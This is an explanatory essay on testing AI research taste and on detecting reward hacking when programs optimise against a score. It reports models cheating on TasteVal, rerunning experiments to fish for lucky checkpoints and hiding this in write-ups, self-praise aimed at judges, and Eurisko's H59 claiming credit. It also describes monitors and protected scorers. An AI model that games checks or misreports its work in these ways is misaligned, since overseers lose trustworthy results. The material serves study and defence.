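Jaffe and Sherburn compare the model and the expert at the lower of their two final scores. The one that finished lower counts as having used all 40 hours, and the other counts only the hours it needed to reach that score. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If it ends on a score that the expert had passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn measure against Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units, because the basic formula doesn't count how far a model gets beyond the expert's best score.

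| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers vary greatly between them.

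### Fast savings and slow scores

The multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that, while final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

The two trends are compatible because scores tend to level off during a run. Suppose an expert's score is 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that is 0.05 ahead throughout reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and ends on 1.05. Its final score is only 5% higher, but its compute multiplier is 2. Once scores level off, a small improvement in the result saves a lot of computing time. The 3-month doubling therefore means that models reach a good result sooner, not that their research gets twice as good every three months.

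The experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

TasteVal also makes the work easier than most research. The problem is given, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the Researcher can see its score on a validation set that closely resembles the final test. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version that withheld the validation set and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts used for comparison could still see their scores. But one would expect such drops if the models' success depends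 partly on having a reliable score to improve.

None of this tests whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. Yet one of their forecasts assumes that this ability improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments. For that forecast, they put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a model of how AI development might speed up. The chance that improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate by itself rose from 51% to 88%.

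### How TasteVal limited cheating

After each run, an auditor built on Opus 5.5 read the logs and checked whether any submission had broken the task's rules to get its score. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed each flagged case by hand and removed the invalid submissions. They found no cheating in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting. Some other models cheated, most often Kimi K2.5, in 10% of its runs. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on the validation set.

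The design of the tasks left little room for cheating in the first place:

- The Researcher cannot run code or open the test set.
- The Coder can run the scoring script but cannot change it.
- The server removes test scores from everything the Researcher sees.
- One monitor reads each experiment description before the Coder does, and another reads each report before the Researcher does.
- People and AI systems tried to break every task before the experts attempted it.

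Lenat arrived at a similar solution when he moved part of Eurisko's code out of reach of rules like H59. TasteVal goes further by putting the whole scoring process beyond the Researcher's control.

People checked only what the auditor, Opus 5.5, flagged, so any cheating it failed to recognise would have gone unnoticed, including in its own runs. The models may also have behaved well because they expected someone to check. In about half of the 16 Fable 5.1 runs that Jaffe and Sherburn examined for this, the model discussed how a grader might view its submission, and it often chose the stricter reading of a rule to avoid disqualification.

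### Choices that only later work can settle

A TasteVal experiment produces a score within hours, but a bad choice in a long project can look reasonable for much longer. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise the better choice when it arises. The researchers searched 3,809 records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning tasks for forks, points where the agent could go in two directions and one turned out better. Some forks came from two attempts at the same task that began alike and then diverged, only one of which succeeded. Others came from a single attempt in which the agent took a wrong turn, failed, and later finished the task another way.

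The model under test sees the task, the record up to the fork, and a neutral description of each direction. Pan and colleagues discarded a question if every model in a panel could answer it from the two descriptions alone, or if any of them disagreed with the label after reading the full record. This left 502 of 4,657 candidates. As in Tong and colleagues' tests, a model had to answer correctly with the two directions presented in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

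GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 59.7%. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when a fact already in the record ruled out one direction, but only 21.0% when substantial further work was needed to show which was better.

Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 0.2 points lower at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. In TasteVal, by contrast, Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its low setting to 1.29 at its highest. A likely explanation is that TasteVal's Researcher can use the extra reasoning to plan an experiment that will settle the question, while a model facing one of these forks has to predict the answer.

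Models may score near guessing on the hardest forks because the record contains nothing that would let anyone choose well, so a low score doesn't prove that their judgement is poor. Two human reviewers read summaries of what happened after 100 of the forks, and 170 of their 172 clear verdicts agreed with the labels. This agreement shows that the labels fit the outcomes, but not that a good researcher could have predicted those outcomes. Models can learn some of this judgement, however. Pan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the reasoning of a teacher that knew which direction had worked. The trained model made better choices on new tasks and completed more of a separate set of software tasks.

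Choosing a definition is like the hardest of these forks, because the definition's value depends on work that nobody has done yet and is hard to judge from its form. It is harder in other ways, because a fork has two options with a shared history and a known result for each, usually within one project. The Legendre symbol has no such comparison, since nobody saw how number theory would have developed without it.

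Researchers could create such a comparison on a small scale by taking two copies of a theorem-proving agent with the same library, giving each a different new definition, and counting how many theorems from a fixed set each copy proves. Repeating this enough times to average out luck would provide labelled forks for definitions, although somebody would still have to choose the theorems.

### Finding a new method

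TasteVal lets the Researcher choose a method as well as experiments, but known methods seem to be enough. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' official submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did any of the human experts' submissions, of which 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed the structure of a known component. Because neither group invented a method, the tasks cannot show whether models are worse than people at doing so.

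The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours for the task. Epoch AI compared their work with SDPO, a human method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) that neither model had seen. When a model learns to program by trial and error, the usual training signal is only whether each attempt worked. SDPO also turns feedback such as error messages into a much more detailed signal.

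On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for time. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

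These percentages compare the models with SDPO, a human-developed method that Epoch AI chose because it worked. Many human teams with the same resources would presumably have found nothing as good. But newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Success therefore required judging how much evidence was needed before giving up, as well as having the right idea.

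In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found the same fault when there was no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model normally handles. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

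Reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped an idea as soon as it failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One reviewer observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

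The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. In up to fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. This suggests that models can recognise weak research better than they can repair it. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

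Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The reviewers had already answered these questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also disclose that members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures.

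Sol at least reported its negative result honestly there, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the main runs. But the same model inflated its results in Epoch AI's test. One plausible reason is that Epoch AI had asked for a better benchmark score, which lucky reruns can produce, while a paper could report a negative result.

### Comparing proposals with later research

Testing how well a model chooses problems requires a record of which problems were worth choosing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use researchers' subsequent work as that record. They had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers in those areas released between January and August 2026.

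Citation overlap is the number of sources two documents share divided by the number that either one cites. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a human paper cites 30, and 10 are the same, the overlap is 10/40 = 0.25. Each proposal is scored by its closest match among the human papers, and each human paper by its closest match among the proposals. To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judges under which headings two summaries agree, and agreement counts for more under headings where it is rare.

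Researchers seldom duplicate each other's work, so all the scores are low. The 2026 papers matched one another at 10.5% to 13.9% on ideas, depending on the area, which Zhong and colleagues call the human level. The models averaged 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on citations.

Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Most sets of proposals had 300 members, while the sets of human papers had between 1,136 and 5,188, and a larger set has more chances of a match. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged the sets for two models to the size of the human ones, matching rose a little and then levelled off well below that of the human papers. The human authors also had newer information, since a paper from August could respond to one from January. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the figures may understate what leading models can do.

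Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a community works on but rarely arrive at the same concrete approaches. As a test of this on the papers about automated research, the next table gives the share of human papers that had a match under each heading when the models were assigned topics.

| Heading | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
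| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

DeepSeek fits the conclusion, because it reached 18% of the human level on problems and only 10% on approaches. Llama shows no such drop, reaching about 28% on problems and 35% on approaches. Both models missed most of the specific problems that researchers chose, but they covered broader categories well. With assigned topics, DeepSeek's proposals included nearly all the kinds of task and method that the community used, though they combined them differently.

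### Is it a fault to differ from the community?

A low match could mean that a model has poor taste, or that its proposals include opportunities researchers have missed. Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which were which. Half of the proposals shared an idea with a human paper. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

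| Rating | 2026 papers | Proposals with a match | Proposals without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The evidence for this is modest. Reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed less often than the matched ones but rated the two groups almost the same overall, and each group had only 48 proposals. The comparison with human papers is also uneven. Authors tend to drop ideas that fail, so published ideas have mostly been tried and found to work, while the proposals are untried. And the blinding often failed, since reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers.

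Matching the research community's ideas was a poor sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but received by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. Human papers scored about the same overall whether a proposal matched them (50.0) or not (49.0). Ratings of individual proposals also varied widely. One reviewer gave 75 to an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 and mistook it for a published paper.

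Differing from the community is therefore not a fault in itself, but most of the ways these models differ from it do not look promising. If a program can generate thousands of proposals, their average quality matters less than whether the program can pick out the few good ones. Expert ratings can't fully settle whether it can, because the reviewers belong to the community whose taste is in question. Someone would have to carry out a sample of the unmatched proposals and see how many worked.

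### Problem, method and experiment

The five tests leave different choices to the model.

| Test | Problem | Method | Experiments | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Given, with a score | Chosen, and known methods suffice | Chosen and run | Best expert's score |
| Pan and colleagues | Given | Choice of two directions | Choice of two directions | Which direction worked |
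| Owen and Bye | Given, with a score | Must be new | Chosen and run | Gain from a human method |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Given, without a score | Chosen, and should be original | Chosen and run | Authors' reviews |
| Zhong and colleagues | Chosen within an area | Chosen | Planned only | Later papers and expert ratings |

Differences between models do not explain the conflicting results, because some models took several of the tests. Opus 4.8 came close to the best human expert in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84, yet wrote both of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. GPT-5.6 Sol had a multiplier of 0.59 and the highest score on the forks, but achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Both models did well when they could combine known methods and check their progress against a quick, reliable score, but much worse when they needed a new method or had to decide what would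 count as a good answer.

The evidence is thinnest for the choice of problems. Four of the tests supply the problem, and the fifth compares the model's choice with other people's choices, which reflect taste rather than results. A test against results would have to let agents choose among many problems, give them equal resources, and measure how much their answers help with later work that the agents did not select.

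Mathematics has the same three levels. Testing a conjecture on examples is an experiment, a proof strategy is a method, and deciding which conjectures to state and which definitions to study is a choice of problem. TasteVal is encouraging for a program that already has a conjecture and a fast way to check its progress, but it gives no reason to expect the program would choose to study primes rather than Gowers's hexal numbers.

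## How to tell when a taste score is being gamed

A program that chooses its own conjectures and definitions needs a score to rank them. Every score so far, from AM's Worth to the ratings of judges trained on citations, is sometimes wrong. Even random errors do more harm than one might expect, because a search for high scores also finds candidates whose scores are too high.

### The best of a hundred candidates

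Suppose a judge scores 100 new definitions. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's errors follow the same distribution and have nothing to do with the values:

score = true value + error

According to John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws are 5.015 apart on average, so the highest averages about 2.51. Each score is the sum of two independent quantities, so scores vary more than true values and have a standard deviation of √2. The top score therefore averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.5.

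Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real:

real share = variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Here that fraction is 1/(1 + 1), so on average only about 1.8 of the winning definition's score is true value, and the rest is luck. If the judge's errors had twice the standard deviation, the winner would score 5.6 on average but be worth only 1.1, so a less accurate judge would give a higher winning score to a worse definition.

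The judge in this example is unbiased, but *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option disappoints on average even when the estimates are unbiased. In their illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, but the highest estimate averages 0.85. Picking the top scorer still makes sense, as Eric Neyman explains in *How much do you believe your results*, because a higher score means a higher expected value. That expected value is just lower than the score.

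### When errors have heavy tails

That advice depends on how the errors are distributed. Normal errors are almost never huge. The Cauchy distribution also has a single central peak, but about 3% of its draws exceed 10. The table compares the two, with true values still standard normal. It gives the median score for Cauchy errors because their average is undefined.

| Candidates | Average top score, normal errors | Its true value | Median top score, Cauchy errors | Its average true value |
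|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 46 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4,600 | 0.0006 |

A definition that scores 46 almost certainly does so because of one enormous error, so its score is very weak evidence of its value. With Cauchy errors, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 definitions is worse than choosing the higher-scoring of two. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the required score rises, the expected value of a selected candidate approaches that of an unselected one.

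Real errors can be heavy-tailed or light-tailed. David Bailey (2016) studied 41,000 scientific measurements and found that the differences between repeated measurements of the same quantity often followed a nearly Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails. Scores from the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly normally distributed, which suggests lighter tails. Among taste scores, ratios like T₀ are the obvious danger, since a chain of useless definitions can double T₀ with every step. A judge that rates from 0 to 9 can't make an error larger than 9, but a bounded score can stop distinguishing candidates. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers to a question got full marks for 41.2% of questions.

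The assumption that errors are independent of value is also doubtful. A discussion under the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives the example of a judge whose errors are normally distributed for ordinary candidates and zero for very good or very bad ones. Selecting hard for high scores then picks overrated ordinary candidates, even though the errors have light tails and the judge would score an excellent candidate correctly.

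### Four causes

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons why a measure stops tracking a goal when somebody selects for the measure. All four can affect a program that explores mathematics.

A useless definition can score well by chance. Suppose a program tests 100 such definitions, each on 20 theorems that its prover has an even chance of proving anyway. The luckiest definition will seem to help with 15 or 16 of them. On 20 new theorems, its score will fall to about 10.

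A score that works on theorems people wrote can also fail on statements a program generates. Among human-written theorems, a long proof of a short statement is a reasonable sign of depth. The statement "the millionth prime is 15,485,863" is short and takes an enormous number of steps to verify from the axioms, so a score that rewards long proofs of short statements would rank it above nearly all of those theorems. Contributors to Mathlib have little reason to write such statements, but a program can produce any number of them.

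Confusing a sign of value with its cause is a different mistake. Mathematicians prove many lemmas about a definition because they find it valuable, so frequent use is a fairly good sign that a definition is important. If a program proves fifty trivial lemmas about Gowers's hexal numbers, it raises their use count by fifty without making them any more important.

In active manipulation, a program interferes with the scoring itself. Eurisko's rule H59 did this by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries. A modern program might add a comment calling a routine lemma the key result of the chapter. *OPD Before RL* describes a similar case where models wrote that their answers were correct and the judge could reward them for it.

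The remedy depends on the kind of failure. New tests or a discount on high scores can correct for chance error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that failure outside the familiar range is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply once a search leaves that range. The other two kinds require checking how a candidate got its score.

### What happens when models train against a judge

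Gao and colleagues made the decline measurable in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the small ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest small-model score, this formula fitted the true gain:

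true gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 for the best of about 150 answers and drops to 0.66 for the best of 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried. Normal chance error can't explain the drop, because it would leave the true score rising. They mainly blame using the small reward models outside their range.

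Training the reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the peak gain follows a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Taste datasets are usually at or near the small end of this range.

Recent experiments use language models as judges, often with a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should do. The reward is the weighted share of items the judge ticks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

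*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares two scores for medical answers. One measures how much of a checklist the answer covers. The other uses criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly says that the user needs emergency care.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used three leading models to compare medical answers from before and after training, both with and without the rubric.

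| Experiment | Score close to the training reward | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Rose to 72% | 31.2% at its peak near step 240, then 28.2% on average over steps 400 to 600 |
| Yang and colleagues, science | Kept rising | 67.5% at its peak near step 200, then about 46% at step 600 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 4-billion-parameter model | 26.6 before training, 32.1 after | 54.1 before training, 26.0 after |
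| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong training judge | With the rubric, judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions | Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% |

In the last row, the judges mostly applied the rubric correctly, so the problem was the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in a sample of rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A taste score could easily have the same imbalance, because listing features of good theorems is easier than listing all the ways a theorem can be pointless.

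Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge by having it give a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally started sooner if, early in training, answers with the feature succeeded about as often as other answers. When answers with the feature failed more often, the ordinary reward discouraged the feature and delayed the exploit.

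Training against a judge doesn't always end badly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's answers in writing and dialogue. These experiments didn't involve mathematical taste. The closest case is the conjecturer that Bailey and colleagues trained without a Guide, which ended up writing mostly long lists of alternatives. Most of the independent measures here are language models, which may share blind spots with the judges they check.

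### Tests for gaming

A measure not used in training can expose any of the four causes, provided it does not share the score's flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a model's prompt raised its score for matching reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the explanations' wording, and a separate measure showed that it was no better at identifying defects.

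Changing the judge is not enough to make a measure independent. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the judges detected the decline only when they stopped using the rubric. A general benchmark can also miss the problem. One of Wang and colleagues' models learned to praise itself, and its score for following instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general test of chat models, stayed about the same. A measure also stops being independent once researchers use it to decide which version of a model to keep.

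You can test whether a library's stored lemmas help by removing or shuffling them and comparing results at equal compute, as in the audits of LEGO-Prover. But this test measures usefulness for only one set of problems, so a library of trivial arithmetic facts can pass it, and a deep definition will fail if none of the problems need it.

Comparison with dull variants can reveal a flaw in a score before any training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Rewording an answer changed its reward by about 1 point. Mentioning a specific item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. An answer could therefore drop that advice, mention an item and score higher.

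The same method works for theorems. Adding an unnecessary condition or a trivial fact, or padding the proof, should not raise the score. But this finds only the flaws that somebody thought to test. A score trained on such variants may also end up detecting how they were made, as Gangloff's weights did.

Checking who received credit for what would have caught H59. A program can delete a credited lemma and see whether the proof still works without it. Mahmoud and colleagues did something similar for rubric items, looking only at those that the training judge had newly begun to tick:

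wrong credit = weight of new ticks that all three independent judges reject / weight of all new ticks

Over the medical run, this ratio rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The ratio shows what training is currently rewarding, while an average score also includes everything the model could already do. But a credit check doesn't show whether the result was worth finding, since a lemma may be essential to the proof of a worthless theorem.

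Researchers should also plot the score and an independent outcome as optimisation increases. Yang and colleagues look for the outcome falling while the score rises, which a constant bias cannot cause. A constant gap between the curves is not evidence of gaming, because a judge that overrates every candidate by two points still ranks them correctly. Plotting each part of the score separately also helps, because Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts fell while the total rose.

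These plots don't show what would happen if training continued. Two of Wang and colleagues' models began to exploit the judge only after step 450, so a 400-step run would have made those judges look safe. Measuring outcomes frequently can also take a lot of resources. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires fewer resources, which compares the probability the model assigns to the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the independent score's peak.

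The last safeguard is to keep the scorer where the program cannot change it. Lenat's protected code and TasteVal's server both do this. Developers can test the protection by having the program try to alter the scoring code, and by recalculating the program's scores with a clean copy. But the program still writes the text the judge reads, so it can praise its own work there without changing the scorer.

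*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends letting fixed mechanical checks overrule a judge's approval. In mathematics, such checks can reject a false theorem or an exact duplicate, but they can't reject a theorem for being dull.

### Why taste is harder to audit

A second proof checker can quickly settle doubts about a proof, however strange it looks, but doubts about a definition may take decades to settle, or more than a century in the case of the Legendre symbol. Training runs are too short for that, so researchers have to use early outcomes, such as how many theorems a definition helps prove in its first month. These outcomes are also proxies, and a program can learn to exploit them.

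An original idea can look like one that games the score. Both may be unlike anything in the training data, and both may get a high score from one judge and low scores from the rest. Suppose a program finds 10,000 strange, high-scoring definitions, of which ten are valuable and the others exploit flaws in the score. An audit that rejects 95% of the exploits and only 10% of the valuable definitions would pass nine valuable ones along with about 500 exploits. A stricter audit would reject more exploits but might also reject the nine valuable definitions.

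One could instead estimate how often the audit's rejections are wrong by taking a random sample of the rejected definitions and allowing enough time to try proving theorems with them. But if only one rejected definition in a thousand is valuable, a sample of several hundred will probably contain none.

### The case against a fixed score

H59 is a good argument for not letting a program change its own score, but a score that never changes can misjudge concepts. AM, for example, dropped exponentiation because it found no pattern in it using its fixed rules. New mathematics also sometimes changes what counts as a good definition, as algebraic number theory did for "prime", and a fixed score will still be based on the old standard.

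A fixed score is also easier to exploit. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can keep using the same trick if every step rewards the same criteria. When they ignored a random half of the criteria at each step, the model still learned to exploit the rubric, but its science score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

A compromise is to let people revise the score at intervals while the program has no access to it. Gao and colleagues estimate that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model k times during a run would raise the final true score by βd × log k, where β measures how quickly optimisation spoils the score and d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Revision does not reduce chance error, but the formula suggests that it helps most when the program has moved far from its starting point, which is where new kinds of mathematics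 would be.

Revising the judge also gives the program an indirect way to influence its score. If people update the judge using the program's most successful results, and those results succeeded through gaming, the new judge will learn to score similar results highly. The people revising it therefore need evidence that the program did not select, such as trials of randomly chosen candidates, including some that the old score rejected. They also need to keep old versions of the score for comparison. If a new version gives high scores to a family of definitions that every earlier version rated poorly, that could be the start of a new field or a new exploit, and someone will have to work with the definitions to find out.
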